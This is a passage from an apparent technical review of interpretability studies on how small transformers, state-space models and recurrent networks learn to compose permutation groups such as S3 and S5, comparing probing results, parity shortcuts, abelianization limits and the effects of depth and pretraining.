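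In Jiang's simplest example, a model stores a two-valued quantity y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the model also uses the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though y is still available. Its accuracy doesn't change if it uses the second, even when its output depends entirely on y.

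Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five architectures on parity, S3 and the nesting depth of brackets, with four runs for each combination. Jiang then deleted one direction from the networks' vectors and trained a new probe on the altered vectors. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For Mamba, a state-space model, accuracy on parity was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after.

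To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang deleted the probe's direction, then repeatedly trained a new probe and deleted its direction, stopping when a new probe did no better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. The damage to the model is the share of its above-chance accuracy that it loses. The table gives the averages for the transformers, whose vectors have 128 dimensions.

| Task | Directions deleted | New probe afterwards (chance) | Cost to the model | Cost of deleting as many random directions |
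|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 0.656 (0.5) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| S3 | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 96.8% | 3.9% |

Deleting one direction had reduced performance on these two tasks by between 0 and 4.9 per cent in all the architectures. An appendix reports a drop of about 32 per cent for the transformer on parity, and Jiang does not reconcile this with that range. The argument about refitting does not depend on which figure is right.

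In principle, the task requires far fewer than 96 directions. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, removing the differences between the class averages is enough. As *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out, for a label with two classes this means removing only the direction that joins the two averages. In Jiang's example that direction is the diagonal, and removing it leaves both classes at the same point. For the six states of S3, five directions are always enough. Jiang's result therefore shows the risk of deleting the direction a *probe* happens to find, but it does not count against experiments such as Zhang and Li's on S4, which exchanged the direction between the average even and the average odd state.

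The large accuracy drops in the table are also less surprising than they look. On parity and S3, Jiang deleted the directions after the transformer's last layer, where only a normalization step and the output layer remain. Because the output layer is linear, it is unlikely to find an answer that no linear probe can read. But one Mamba run on parity kept its full accuracy after a new probe's accuracy had fallen to 0.514, so chance-level probe accuracy does not guarantee that the information is gone.

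Jiang also tested Pythia-160M, the pretrained model that Li and colleagues used. Deleting up to 256 of its 768 dimensions reduced its above-chance accuracy on parity by 71 per cent, while deleting random directions reduced it by 2.4 per cent. The standard deviation over four runs was 35 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

None of these experiments deletes parity partway through the state computation, nor do Li and colleagues report doing so elsewhere. In a parity-associative model of S3, one could remove the parity direction after layer 3 and check the final answers. If the model lost only the parity, it would still find the right cluster and answer correctly half the time. If accuracy fell to one in six, that would indicate that merging blocks also depends on the parity stored earlier.

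### From a curve to an algorithm

Jiang's layer-by-layer results also make it harder to infer an algorithm from the shape of a probe curve. The figures below are probe accuracies for sequences of 40 actions, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last row gives the share of states that a scan would finish if it doubled the number of actions it combined at each layer.

| Model and task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
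|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S3 | 0.181 | 0.285 | 0.455 | 0.913 |
| Mamba, S3 | 0.166 | 0.303 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| LSTM (recurrent network), S3 | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.263 | 1.000 |
| Transformer, parity | 0.106 | 0.394 | 0.659 | 0.999 |
| Ideal scan | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Mamba comes closer to a steady doubling than the transformer does, although it has no attention heads to fetch earlier blocks. It may still combine blocks in a tree, which state-space models can do in theory. But the curve alone is not enough to establish this, let alone to identify the attention-based scan that Li and colleagues describe.

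The parity row is another reason not to infer a tree from gradual readability alone. Parity also becomes readable gradually, even though attention can compute it without a tree by counting odd actions over the whole sequence at once. The average also hides large differences between runs, whose third-layer values range from 0.266 to 0.951.

All the trained models in the table are ahead of the ideal scan. Part of the reason may be that Jiang's S3 sequences contain only two different actions, so there are just 128 possible openings of seven actions, few enough for a layer to memorize. A rescaled value of 0.2 on S3 is also ambiguous, because a probe can reach it either by decoding a fifth of the states exactly or by decoding only the parity of all of them. Li and colleagues' breakdown by length can separate these cases.

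The profiles change with the task. On parity and S3, the state is most readable at the last layer in every architecture. On nesting depth, it is almost perfectly readable after the transformer's first layer, with a rescaled accuracy of 0.993, but becomes readable later in Mamba. Jiang tried to derive a rule from this pattern, but its predictions for three new tasks all failed.

Changing only the training target can have the same effect. Jiang trained two groups of transformers on the same bracket sequences, one to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and the other to predict the nesting depth. A third-layer probe for bracket type was 96.1 per cent accurate in the first group and 54.3 per cent accurate in the second, with chance at 50 per cent.

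Probe results for permutation models also depend on the training targets. When He and colleagues supervised only the final product, a probe for its parity stayed near chance, between 0.47 and 0.53. The parity was probably absent, rather than present in a form the probe couldn't read, because models trained to predict only the parity also stayed at chance. Li and colleagues did find early parity, but in models trained to give every intermediate state.

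Models can reach the same answers on the same task with very different probe results. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave models a single permutation of 16 nodes and asked which node they would reach after a given number of steps. They compared a transformer that runs the same four layers eight times with an ordinary 32-layer one. On four-step questions, probes found the intermediate nodes one after another in the looped model, which had the answer by layer 16. In the ordinary model, probes found none of these nodes in the first 25 layers, then found all of them and the answer between layers 26 and 30. The researchers used shuffled labels to check that the probes were not just fitting noise.

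The late appearance in the ordinary model does not prove that its first 25 layers did nothing. The probes read only the position just before the answer, so the model could have prepared information elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. Sesodia and colleagues also swapped vectors from a question with a different starting node into the looped model, and the results showed that it used the intermediate steps to reach its answer.

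For the permutation models, the shape of the state curve is therefore the least informative part of the probing evidence, behind the early parity signal and the agreement with patching. But both of Li and colleagues' probes test only for properties of the state, and most products in a scan are not states. After layer 3 of an ideal scan over a hundred actions, 92 positions hold only the product of their last eight actions. Position 50, for example, holds a_43 a_44 ... a_50, which a probe could be trained to read. If the model doubles the length of its blocks at each layer, this product should become readable at layer 3, and the product of the last sixteen actions only at layer 4.

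## What models still get right on sequences too long for them

A model's mistakes also give evidence about its algorithm. When a sequence is too long for a model to compose exactly, the model may get the whole answer wrong or still get part of it right. What it gets right should depend on whether it uses the plain scan or the parity-associative scan.

Li and colleagues measured their models' accuracy on the state and its parity at a range of sequence lengths. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to about the training length and then fell steeply. The cutoff length is the length at which accuracy first drops below 98 per cent, and a model can have different cutoffs for the state and the parity.

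In the parity-associative models, parity has a much longer cutoff than the state. Their separate count of odd actions can remain correct after the scan has failed. In the plain-scan models the two cutoffs are equal, as expected, because once the product leaves out even one random action, the model can only guess both the state and its parity. The plain-scan models also tend to stay accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models do.

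The models also differ in their wrong answers. Of the Pythia-sized models that Zhang and Li trained on S3, the one that learned parity first divided at least 99 per cent of its probability almost evenly among the three states with the right parity when it could not find the exact state. The models that resembled a plain scan concentrated their probability on particular states, which could be wrong, and gave only half of it to states with the right parity. A model that correctly multiplied an incomplete set of actions would make this kind of mistake.

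On short sequences, the two types of model can look identical. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on S3 with sequences of 10 actions, then 25, 50 and 100. At 25 actions, all five got both the parity and the state right. A difference appeared only at 50 actions, which the two associative-scan models could handle and the three parity-associative models could not.

A sequence can be too long for a model even if it is no longer than the training sequences. The small transformers that Zhang and Li studied were trained on sequences of 100 actions but learned to compose only the first few exactly. The models' predictions at the remaining positions follow a simple rule, which applies to many groups besides S3 and S5.

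### Coarse and fine classes

Parity divides the 24 permutations of S4 into two classes, so identifying the parity leaves 12 possible states. S4 also has a finer quotient, S3. Four objects can be split into two pairs in three ways: 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Every permutation of the objects also permutes these three pairings, which gives a permutation in S3. Four permutations leave all three pairings unchanged: the identity, 2143, 3412 and 4321. The 24 permutations therefore fall into six classes of four, and a model that identifies the class has four states left to choose from.

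Order does not matter for parity, but it does for the six finer classes, which multiply like the members of S3.

Every group has a largest quotient in which the order of multiplication does not matter, called its abelianization. The commutator of two members x and y is xyx⁻¹y⁻¹, the factor that turns yx into xy. The commutators generate a normal subgroup, and its cosets are the elements of the abelianization. Each coset has as many members as this subgroup, a number that Zhang and Li call f.

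In S3, S4 and S5, the commutators generate all the even permutations, so the abelianization is parity and f is 3, 12 and 60 respectively. In A4, the group of 12 even permutations of four objects, the commutators generate only the four permutations that leave unchanged each of the three ways to split the objects into two pairs. Even permutations can only rotate these three pairings, so A4 has three classes of four permutations, and the rotations add modulo 3. In A5, the commutators generate the whole group, so there is only one class and identifying it gives no information about the permutation.

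If a model identifies the class and guesses among its members, its accuracy on the exact state should be

exact accuracy = class accuracy / f

The formula has no adjustable parameters. It extends Li and colleagues' parity account to groups whose classes are unrelated to parity.

### The accuracy of small transformers

The standard transformer in these tests has four layers, four attention heads per layer, vectors of width 256 and 3.16 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Pythia-160M. Zhang and Li trained it on fresh random sequences of 100 actions drawn from the whole group, with the correct state as the target at every position. They usually trained three models per group, each for 74,219 updates on 256 sequences per update. They measured accuracy from the 17th action to the 100th, to leave out the short openings that the models compose exactly.

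The table gives the range across each group's models. SL(2,3) is a group of 24 matrices, and C8 is addition modulo 8. The A4 and SL(2,3) models in the table had twice the usual number of updates.

| Group | Members | Class size f | 1/f | Classes right | States right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 99.89–99.92% | 33.29–33.36% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25.00% | 99.97% | 25.00–25.01% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.50% | 99.95–99.98% | 12.45–12.49% |
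| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 99.77–99.98% | 8.29–8.35% |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 79.36–99.99% | 1.31–1.66% |
| A5 | 60 | 60 | 1.67% | – | 1.65–1.68% |
| C8 | 8 | 1 | 100% | – | 98.49–99.45% |

A4 and SL(2,3) both have three classes that add modulo 3, so the counting task is the same, but SL(2,3) has twice as many members in each class and its models are half as accurate. S5 and A5 have the same class size and nearly the same accuracy. This is twice the chance rate of one in 120 for S5, but only the chance rate for A5, because the A5 models learned nothing about the long sequences.

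The formula also works for a model that has not finished learning the classes. One S5 model got the parity right only 79.4 per cent of the time. Dividing that by 60 gives a predicted accuracy of 1.32 per cent, and the measured accuracy was 1.31 per cent.

Zhang and Li examined the individual predictions of an A4 model with the usual amount of training and found that it spread its probability almost evenly over the members of the right class. It identified the class in 99.96 per cent of cases and the state in 24.98 per cent. On average, it put only 0.05 per cent of its probability outside the right class, and its predictions within the class differed from an even split by 0.0002 bits. Putting all the probability on one member would give a difference of 2 bits. Accuracy alone can't show that the split is even, because a model that always put all its probability on one member of the right class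 would also be right a quarter of the time on A4, as long as its choice was unrelated to the correct answer.

In another test, they clustered states that received similar average predictions, without specifying any classes in advance. They did this for 41 saved transformers from nine groups. In 38 of them, the clusters were exactly the abelianization classes. The other three distinguished every state because they had learned to track states exactly over much of the measured range.

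The rule also extends to infinite groups if the classes are finite. In one such group, a state consists of two unbounded whole numbers and a third number modulo 3. The order in which elements are combined affects only the third number. Transformers trained on this group got the two whole numbers right in 99.96 per cent of cases and the complete state right in about a third of cases, whereas a random guess among infinitely many states would almost never be right.

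### What a model can compute without the order

Zhang and Li call a model order-blind if its answer depends only on how many times each action occurs. They prove that, for sequences of at least three actions, such a model can always compute a given property of the state if and only if the property is the same for all members of each abelianization class.

The counts of each action determine the class in the abelianization, because order does not matter there. S3 illustrates why an order-blind model can recover nothing more. In the notation of rotations and parities, (0,1) followed by (1,0) gives (2,1), while the reverse order gives (1,1). An order-blind model must give the same output for both. The same holds if a third action comes before the two, and varying that action produces other pairs of states that share a parity and differ by one rotation. These pairs connect all three even states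 with each other and all three odd states with each other, so the model cannot distinguish any states of the same parity.

The argument requires the third action. With only two, a model that ignores their order can also determine whether the product is the identity, because xy is the identity exactly when yx is.

The theorem is about properties that a model can report without error on every sequence. An order-blind model could still do better than 1/f on average, since some collections of actions favour particular states. If a sequence from S3 contains only rotations, for instance, the counts determine the state completely. A second theorem limits this advantage. Let C_t be the best possible accuracy of an order-blind model on t random actions from a finite group. C_t never increases with t, and

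0 ≤ C_t − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1))

For S3, the bound on the advantage is 0.6 percentage points at 17 actions, and the actual advantage is smaller. Direct calculation gives a best order-blind accuracy of 63.4 per cent for three actions, 38.5 per cent for eight and 33.5 per cent for seventeen. Over nearly all of the measured range, then, no model can score above 1/f without using order, and the small transformers reach this limit but do not exceed it.

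The transformers could still be using order in a way that doesn't help, so this agreement does not prove that they ignore it. Zhang and Li tested this by shuffling the actions before each position and comparing the model's full set of output probabilities before and after. They measured the change on a scale from 0 bits, for identical predictions, to 1 bit, for predictions that do not overlap. They also found each model's exact frontier, the longest unbroken prefix on which it gets the state right at least 75 per cent of the time. In 28 models covering seven groups, shuffling changed the predictions beyond the exact frontier by an average of only 0.001 to 0.016 bits, although the same models were sensitive to order within it.

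The models switch abruptly from using order to largely ignoring it. In 23 of 26 models, the predictions stopped depending on order within two positions of the point where they stopped distinguishing the members of a class. The shuffling test included S4 and A4 but not S3 or S5. After the switch, the models remain slightly sensitive to order.

Counting also has a limited range, and in one S4 model it hardly worked beyond the training length. Zhang and Li trained the model for five million updates and tested it on sequences of 128 actions. It got 8.31 per cent of the states right from the 70th action to the 100th, where its training length ended, but only 4.43 per cent from the 101st to the 128th, barely above the chance rate of 4.17 per cent. If it still guessed evenly among states of the same parity, it got the parity right only about 53 per cent of the time on those later actions.

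### One model that kept more than parity

The 1/f limit does not apply to all transformers. Zhang and Li found one S4 model that learned the six classes based on pairings, which an order-blind model cannot do. It composed the first six actions exactly, then identified the right class of four states almost every time up to the 20th action and 72 per cent of the time at the 100th. From the 17th action onwards, when it had the class right, it found the exact state 25.01 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing among the four.

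The S4 model is one of 21 runs on seven groups. Five of the runs showed a quotient between the abelianization and the full state. They were the S4 model, two models on D15 (the symmetries of a regular 15-sided polygon) and two on Q16 (a group with 16 elements). In the three models that had learned an order-sensitive quotient well enough to test, shuffling the actions changed the predicted classes of that quotient by 0.24 to 0.54 bits, but changed the predicted abelianization classes by at most 0.02 bits.

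All 21 runs used a different model, with three layers and width 512, and training sequences that contained only some of the group's members. The S4 model was trained on only odd permutations, which made its task much easier. On the three pairings, every odd permutation acts as a swap. In the formula for S3, each rotation takes its sign from the parity of the state before it. If every action is odd, this parity alternates, so the signs alternate too, whatever the actions are. To find the class, a model can add the rotations at odd positions and subtract those at even positions, which requires only counting and some information about position.

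Experiments on D4, the eight symmetries of a square, support this explanation. When Zhang and Li allowed only two actions, a quarter-turn and a reflection, three-layer models learned to track the exact state over the whole training length. The state then depends only on whether each of three counts is odd or even: the number of quarter-turns, the number of reflections, and the number of quarter-turns at even positions. Models without position information did no better than chance.

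They then allowed a third action, which leaves the square unchanged but shifts every later action by one position, so odd and even positions no longer indicate how many reflections came before a quarter-turn. Three models trained with this extra action were accurate only for the first 23 to 26 actions and guessed between two states after that. A transformer can therefore appear to track order when it is counting by position in a way that works only for the actions in its training set.

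### Why training may stop at the class

One S4 model still had an exact frontier of only 9 after five million updates, by which time it had seen 1.28 billion sequences. At longer positions, it identified the correct one of the six finer classes at most 34.1 per cent of the time, close to the one in three that parity alone allows. Long training helped more on D4, but progress was unsteady. One model's exact frontier reached 37 after three million updates, then fell to 21 by five million.

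Zhang and Li looked for an explanation in the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter affects the loss. A training example whose answer is one member of a class should push the parameters towards that member and away from the others. But training averages the gradient over many examples, so these pushes may cancel out.

To measure this, they took a sequence and changed only its first action, in such a way that the final state ran through every member of its class exactly once. For A4 this gives four sequences with the same class but four different answers. For each one, they isolated the part of the gradient that favours the right member over the rest of its class. If ℓ_1, ..., ℓ_f are these parts, the ratio

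R = |ℓ_1 + ... + ℓ_f| / (|ℓ_1| + ... + |ℓ_f|)

is 1 if they all point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel completely. At the 40th position, R was between 0.8 and 3.3 per cent in nine models trained on A4, SL(2,3) and S4. Gradients of equal size at right angles to each other would give 50, 35 and 29 per cent for the three groups, so there is far more cancellation than one would expect from unrelated examples.

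Short sequences provide a stronger training signal. In the A4 model, the average gradient for distinguishing members was largest at the fifth position, and by the 40th it had fallen to 1.6 per cent of that. This would favour learning positions in order from the start of the sequence, with each solved position making the next one easier. Li and colleagues also observed that their S5 models mastered longer and longer sequences rather than improving at all lengths together.

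Cancellation may still be a symptom of the model's failure to distinguish the four sequences rather than a cause. If a model processes them in nearly the same way, any small change to its parameters will affect its predictions for all four in nearly the same way, and the four pushes will almost cancel. But equal probabilities alone do not guarantee cancellation. For example, a model with a single parameter θ might compute a score θx, where x is 1 or −1 and the right answer depends on the sign of x. At θ = 0 it gives both answers equal probability, but both examples push θ in the same direction, so the model learns at once.

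Zhang and Li also tried to break the cancellation by altering the gradients during training on D4, without changing the model's predictions at each step. A general disturbance did no better than the control. They then added a push towards the parameters that the same model was known to reach later, which improved accuracy near the exact frontier but did not move the frontier. They leave open whether cancellation causes the models to stall.

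In the larger S3 model that had learned parity first, the gradients cancelled almost as completely, with R between 2 and 6 per cent. The parity-associative models of Li and colleagues have the same architecture and also learn parity first, but they then go on to learn the state. If their gradients cancel in the same way, cancellation can delay learning without stopping it.

### Recurrent networks keep other classes

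Recurrent networks go through partial solutions that Zhang and Li did not find in any of their standard transformers. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with about as many parameters as the four-layer transformers. Because these networks update a stored state one action at a time, they can track the right cosets of a subgroup that is not normal. On A5, six networks passed through a stage in which they tracked the positions of two of the five objects. Those positions leave three possible states, and about a third of the networks' predictions were correct. All six then reached near-exact accuracy, though one later lost it. During the partial stage, Zhang and Li swapped only three or seven directions of one layer's stored state at position 50 with those from another sequence. Over the next 50 actions, 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of the predictions matched the positions from the other sequence, updated by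 the actions that followed the swap. On S5, one LSTM reached exact tracking without a parity stage. Five four-layer transformers trained on S5 showed no stage like the one on A5 in 7,430 evaluations, and all ended at parity.

### Why larger models got further

On S3 and S5, the twelve-layer Pythia-160M models of Li and colleagues composed about a hundred actions exactly, while the four-layer transformers of Zhang and Li computed at most the parity. The amount of training data does not explain the difference, since the Pythia models saw 18 million examples, counting repeats, and the four-layer models saw 19 million.

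Depth is the most obvious difference. A scan that doubles the number of actions it covers with each layer covers only 16 in four layers, so a four-layer model cannot use one to compose a hundred permutations from S5, however long it trains. The signed count for S3 might fit in four layers, but the small S3 models did not learn it.

Zhang and Li tested depth directly on S3. They kept the width of Pythia-160M and trained models with 3, 4, 7 and 12 layers from scratch, eight at each depth.

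| Layers | Parameters | Median position where state accuracy first fell below 98% | Learned parity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5 million | 6.5 | 7 of 8 |
| 4 | 105.6 million | 9 | 5 of 8 |
| 7 | 126.9 million | 15 | 7 of 8 |
| 12 | 162.3 million | 39 | 7 of 8 |

Depth clearly helps, and width is a poor substitute for it. The four-layer models have more than 30 times as many parameters as the small transformers but were accurate on only about eight actions. However, these models trained for only 10,000 updates, on about 1.3 million sequences, so the table shows how quickly each depth learns. The shallow models might have been accurate on more actions if trained on the full 18 million.

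On S5, Zhang and Li kept the small width of 256 and trained 36 models at each of three depths for the full 74,219 updates. Parity was learned well ahead of the state by 33 of the 4-layer models, 28 of the 8-layer models and 31 of the 12-layer models, and none of the models resembled a plain scan. One 12-layer S5 model in their collection got 90.5 per cent of the states right, so a small width does not rule out nearly exact tracking. But twelve layers are evidently not enough to make it likely, and something else must have helped the models of Li and colleagues.

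Width is one possible explanation, since Pythia-160M's vectors are three times as wide, which gives each layer more room to multiply permutations. Pretraining on text is another, because it might provide attention heads that can already look up a particular earlier position, as a scan requires. The only direct comparison in a smaller model does not support the pretraining explanation, though it consists of one run each way. After 10,000 updates on S3, a pretrained Pythia-70M lost both the state and the parity at the eighth position. The same model trained from scratch lost the state at the ninth position but kept the parity until the 91st.

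The architecture is an unlikely explanation, because the small transformers use the same basic design as Pythia. If anything, this design does worse at small sizes. On D4, four-layer models built like GPT-2 or Llama had exact frontiers of 15 to 24, while Pythia-type models with two to six layers and about the same number of parameters reached only 3 to 8. Past their exact frontiers, all of these models still guessed between the two members of a class.

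The studies also differ in whether the training sequences repeat. When Zhang and Li ran Li and colleagues' published S5 code, which repeats training data, the model stayed at chance. This was a single run in lower-precision bfloat16, which Li and colleagues used only for much larger models, so rounding may have caused the failure.

Nobody has varied depth, width and pretraining separately on S5 with the same data and a full training budget. Nobody has applied prefix patching to the small transformers either. Prefix patching could show whether they compose the first few actions with a short scan or have memorized these opening sequences. If they use a short scan, they may be parity-associative models that have not finished learning.

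## What decides which mechanism a model learns

Changing only the order of the training data can change which of the two mechanisms a model learns, so the task alone does not determine the mechanism. Architecture and pretraining affect how likely each one is, and some kinds of earlier training almost always determine which one the model learns.

### Two kinds of training curve

Li and colleagues found that the two types of model differ during training. Models that end up with a plain scan get better at predicting the parity and the state at the same time. Parity-associative models first learn the parity at all 100 positions, and only then learn to predict the state.

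Learning parity reduces the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, per position on both S3 and S5. On S3, a model that assigns equal probability to all six states has a loss of ln 6, or 1.79. If it learns only the parity and spreads its probability evenly over the three states that match, its loss falls to ln 3, or 1.10. On S5, the same change lowers the loss from 4.79 to 4.09. The reduction is 39 per cent of the initial loss on S3 but only 14 per cent on S5.

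Plain-scan models still tend to converge faster than models that make this early gain, and to a lower final loss.

To count how often each mechanism appears, Li and colleagues classified each model after 10,000 updates, about 7 per cent of a full training run. They compared the model's cutoff lengths for the state and for parity, and did not wait for the patching and probing patterns because the curves separate early. They do not report how many of these early labels they later checked by patching.

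This rule can classify a model that has barely started to learn as a plain scan, because its two cutoffs are equal. For example, both cutoffs were at the eighth position in Zhang and Li's pretrained Pythia-70M, which from there on got the parity right only 53 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues have a category for models that fit neither type, but they do not give its threshold. In their survey of S5 models, Zhang and Li used a stricter rule, counting a model as resembling a plain scan only if it predicted the state accurately for at least 20 positions and its two cutoffs were within five positions of each other.

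The early label could also become outdated. A model that learns parity first might later develop a scan that carries whole permutations, making the early parity store redundant, but its length curve at 10,000 updates would still put it in the parity group. The counts are therefore best read as showing how models *begin* to learn the task.

### Architecture, pretraining and chance

Li and colleagues call the choice of mechanism a deterministic function of four factors: architecture, size, initial weights and the order of the training data. Those factors determine everything a model learns once the task and training settings are fixed, so it is more informative to measure how much each one changes the odds of learning a given mechanism. To do this, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on S3, starting from either pretrained or random weights and using up to 12 data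 orders.

GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, whether pretrained or not. Pythia models tend to learn the associative scan when pretrained and the parity-associative scan when trained from scratch. Model size has little effect.

Pretraining might have a moderate effect on GPT-2 that these runs could not detect, even though they split about evenly. If 12 runs split six to six, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent. OpenAI also did not train its released GPT-2 models on the Pile, so unless Li and colleagues retrained them, the comparison with Pythia changes the pretraining data as well as the architecture. Pretraining on text does not always push Pythia towards the plain scan either, since the pattern reverses when the same task is written in English sentences.

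Zhang and Li's results broadly support the finding that Pythia models trained from scratch tend to learn parity first. When they compared models of different depths on S3, most models at every depth learned parity first, which also fits the finding that size matters little. But of three other Pythia-160M models they trained from scratch, only one learned parity first, and the other two resembled a plain scan. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference. Their single pretrained Pythia-160M resembled a plain scan, as expected.

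Li and colleagues name three differences between the two architectures but do not test them separately. One is how the models represent position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, while Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between positions. Pythia models trained from scratch tend to learn the parity-associative scan, even though rotary embeddings seem better suited to the plain scan. A scan needs heads that look back a fixed distance, whereas counting odd actions needs information about sequence length, which rotary embeddings do not add to the vectors.

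The families also arrange their layers differently. In GPT-2, attention runs before the feed-forward network, so a single layer can fetch a block and multiply it. In Pythia, the two run in parallel on the same input, so a fetched block reaches the feed-forward network only in the next layer. If every doubling took two layers, twelve layers would be too few to compose a hundred actions. The pretrained Pythia-160M models that compose that many must therefore use their layers more efficiently, perhaps by joining three blocks at once or doing part of the multiplication in attention. A scan takes more layers in the parallel layout, but this does not obviously explain the preference for parity, because a parity-associative model needs a scan too.

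The remaining difference is that GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score the possible outputs, while Pythia uses a separate matrix for each. In this task the actions and the states are the same permutations, so sharing the matrix ties how GPT-2 encodes the action 213 to how it scores the state 213. Nobody has tested whether this affects which mechanism a model learns.

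Zhang and Li varied two of these features separately, but on a different group. They used three-layer models and the version of D4 whose only actions are a quarter-turn and a reflection. The table shows how many of three runs learned to track the exact state.

| Layer design | Fixed position vectors | Rotary embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Pythia type | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

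Both features made a difference, and the Pythia version did worse each time. However, counting by position is enough to solve this task, which favors models with direct information about position. When Zhang and Li allowed all eight symmetries as actions, none of the 12 models in the same four designs learned to track the exact state. These components can evidently change what a model learns, but the experiment does not show why GPT-2 and Pythia differ on S3.

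The learning rate may also matter. Li and colleagues kept it fixed at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Zhang and Li tried two rates with two-layer Mamba-2 models, a type of state-space model. On D4, the models identified the quotient class 42 to 63 per cent of the time at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 98 to 99.9 per cent of the time at 10⁻³. At both rates they still guessed between the two members of the class, so the higher rate helped them learn only the part of the answer that does not depend on the order of multiplication. Mamba-2 has no attention, so learning only the class is not limited to transformers.

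### Training on parity first

Li and colleagues also tried to control which mechanism a model learns by training it on another task first. To encourage the parity-associative scan, they trained the whole model to output 1 when the state was odd and 0 when it was even, then switched to the normal S3 task. GPT-2 and Pythia models trained from scratch both learned the parity-associative scan.

That result is weak evidence about Pythia, which usually learns this mechanism when trained from scratch. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Pythia models pretrained on the Pile, which usually learn the plain scan. The parity task consistently switched them to the parity-associative scan.

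In another version, they trained on parity and the state at the same time. They attached a linear classifier to the residual stream at an early layer, such as layer 3, and added its error to the training loss. The classifier predicted either the parity of the state alone or both the parity and the current action. Models trained either way consistently learned the parity-associative scan, and those that also had to preserve the action usually generalized better. This fits the two-store sketch, in which the scan still needs each position's own action after the model has computed the parity.

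The early classification rule is least reliable for these experiments. A model that has just learned to predict parity over a hundred positions will probably have a long parity cutoff after 10,000 updates on the new task, whichever mechanism it ends up using for the state. The extra classifier creates a similar problem for probes, because it trains the early layer to make parity linearly readable. So neither the length curve nor a successful parity probe would show that later layers use the parity. Patching with pairs of opposite parity could show this, but Li and colleagues report no patching results for these models.

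### Training on invented documents

To encourage the plain scan, Li and colleagues trained models with random initial weights on invented documents before the S3 task. Each document was a sequence of 100 permutations from S3, and the model had to predict the next one. The permutations served only as words, so they were not multiplied together and had no states.

Li and colleagues generated the documents with a topic model, a standard statistical description of text in which each topic has its own word frequencies and each document mixes several topics. They used four topics and chose settings that made a few topics dominate each document and a few permutations dominate each topic. In one topic, for example, 84.5 per cent of the tokens were the permutation 321, and in another, 94.4 per cent were 213.

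After this pretraining, GPT-2 and Pythia models always learned the plain scan. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second set of word frequencies and got the same result. As a control, they pretrained models on documents in which all six permutations were equally likely at every position, which did not change how often each mechanism appeared. Practice with the six tokens and next-token prediction is therefore not enough to change the outcome, and the documents must contain some structure for the model to learn.

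The table brings together the results on S3.

| Model | Training before the S3 task | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | about half each |
| GPT-2 | text | about half each |
| Pythia | none | mostly parity-associative |
| Pythia | text | mostly plain scan |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | topic-model documents | always plain scan |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | parity prediction | parity-associative |
| Pythia | text, then parity prediction | parity-associative |
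| Control models | random documents | no change in the proportions |

### Starting with short sequences

Li and colleagues also tried to favour the plain scan with a curriculum that lengthened sequences from 10 actions to 25, 50 and 100. They reasoned that a parity shortcut would be less useful on short sequences, so a model that began with them would be less likely to learn it. Of the five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the plain scan and three learned the parity-associative scan, about the same split as without a curriculum.

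Five runs were too few to detect anything but a large effect. If the curriculum had raised the chance of a plain scan from 50 to 70 per cent, five runs would still produce two or fewer plain scans about one time in six. Zhang and Li tried a similar curriculum on D4, going from 24 actions to 48 and then 100, and found no clear benefit for exact tracking.

Li and colleagues take the split that appeared at 50 actions as further evidence that a model learns its mechanism early, arguing that what it learned at 25 actions determined whether it could progress. But the types may have diverged only during the 50-action stage. Patching the models at the end of the 25-action stage would show whether they already differed internally.

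### A theory of what networks learn first

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about much simpler networks that suggests why parity comes first. These networks have two layers of weights, receive all the elements of a sequence at once and predict only the final product.

The theorem uses representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the members. A representation that cannot be split into smaller ones is called irreducible, and S3 has three of these. One assigns 1 to every permutation and so carries no information. Another assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, which is parity, because multiplying signs is the same as adding parities modulo 2. The third assigns each permutation a different 2 × 2 matrix, a rotation or reflection of a triangle, and so identifies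 the permutation completely.

In every symmetric group on two or more objects, parity is the only informative representation that needs just one number per permutation. In S5, the next smallest use 4 × 4 matrices. In this sense, parity is the simplest part of the product that a network could learn.

Marchetti and colleagues proved that, when training starts from extremely small weights, their networks learn one irreducible representation at a time. At first, the hidden units barely affect the output, and each slowly turns towards whichever part of the remaining error it can reduce most. Once a group of units has aligned with one representation, its weights grow quickly and the loss drops. The other units then repeat this process on the error that is left, so the loss curve looks like a staircase. The proof assumes that the active units stay aligned with their representation while the loss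 drops, which was approximately true in the experiments.

The next representation to be learned is the one with the highest score:

score = A^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2)

Here k is the number of elements in the sequence and n is the size of the matrices. A measures how strongly the representation is present in the vectors that encode the inputs. C is 1 for representations that are equivalent to their complex conjugates, such as all those of S3, and 2 for the others.

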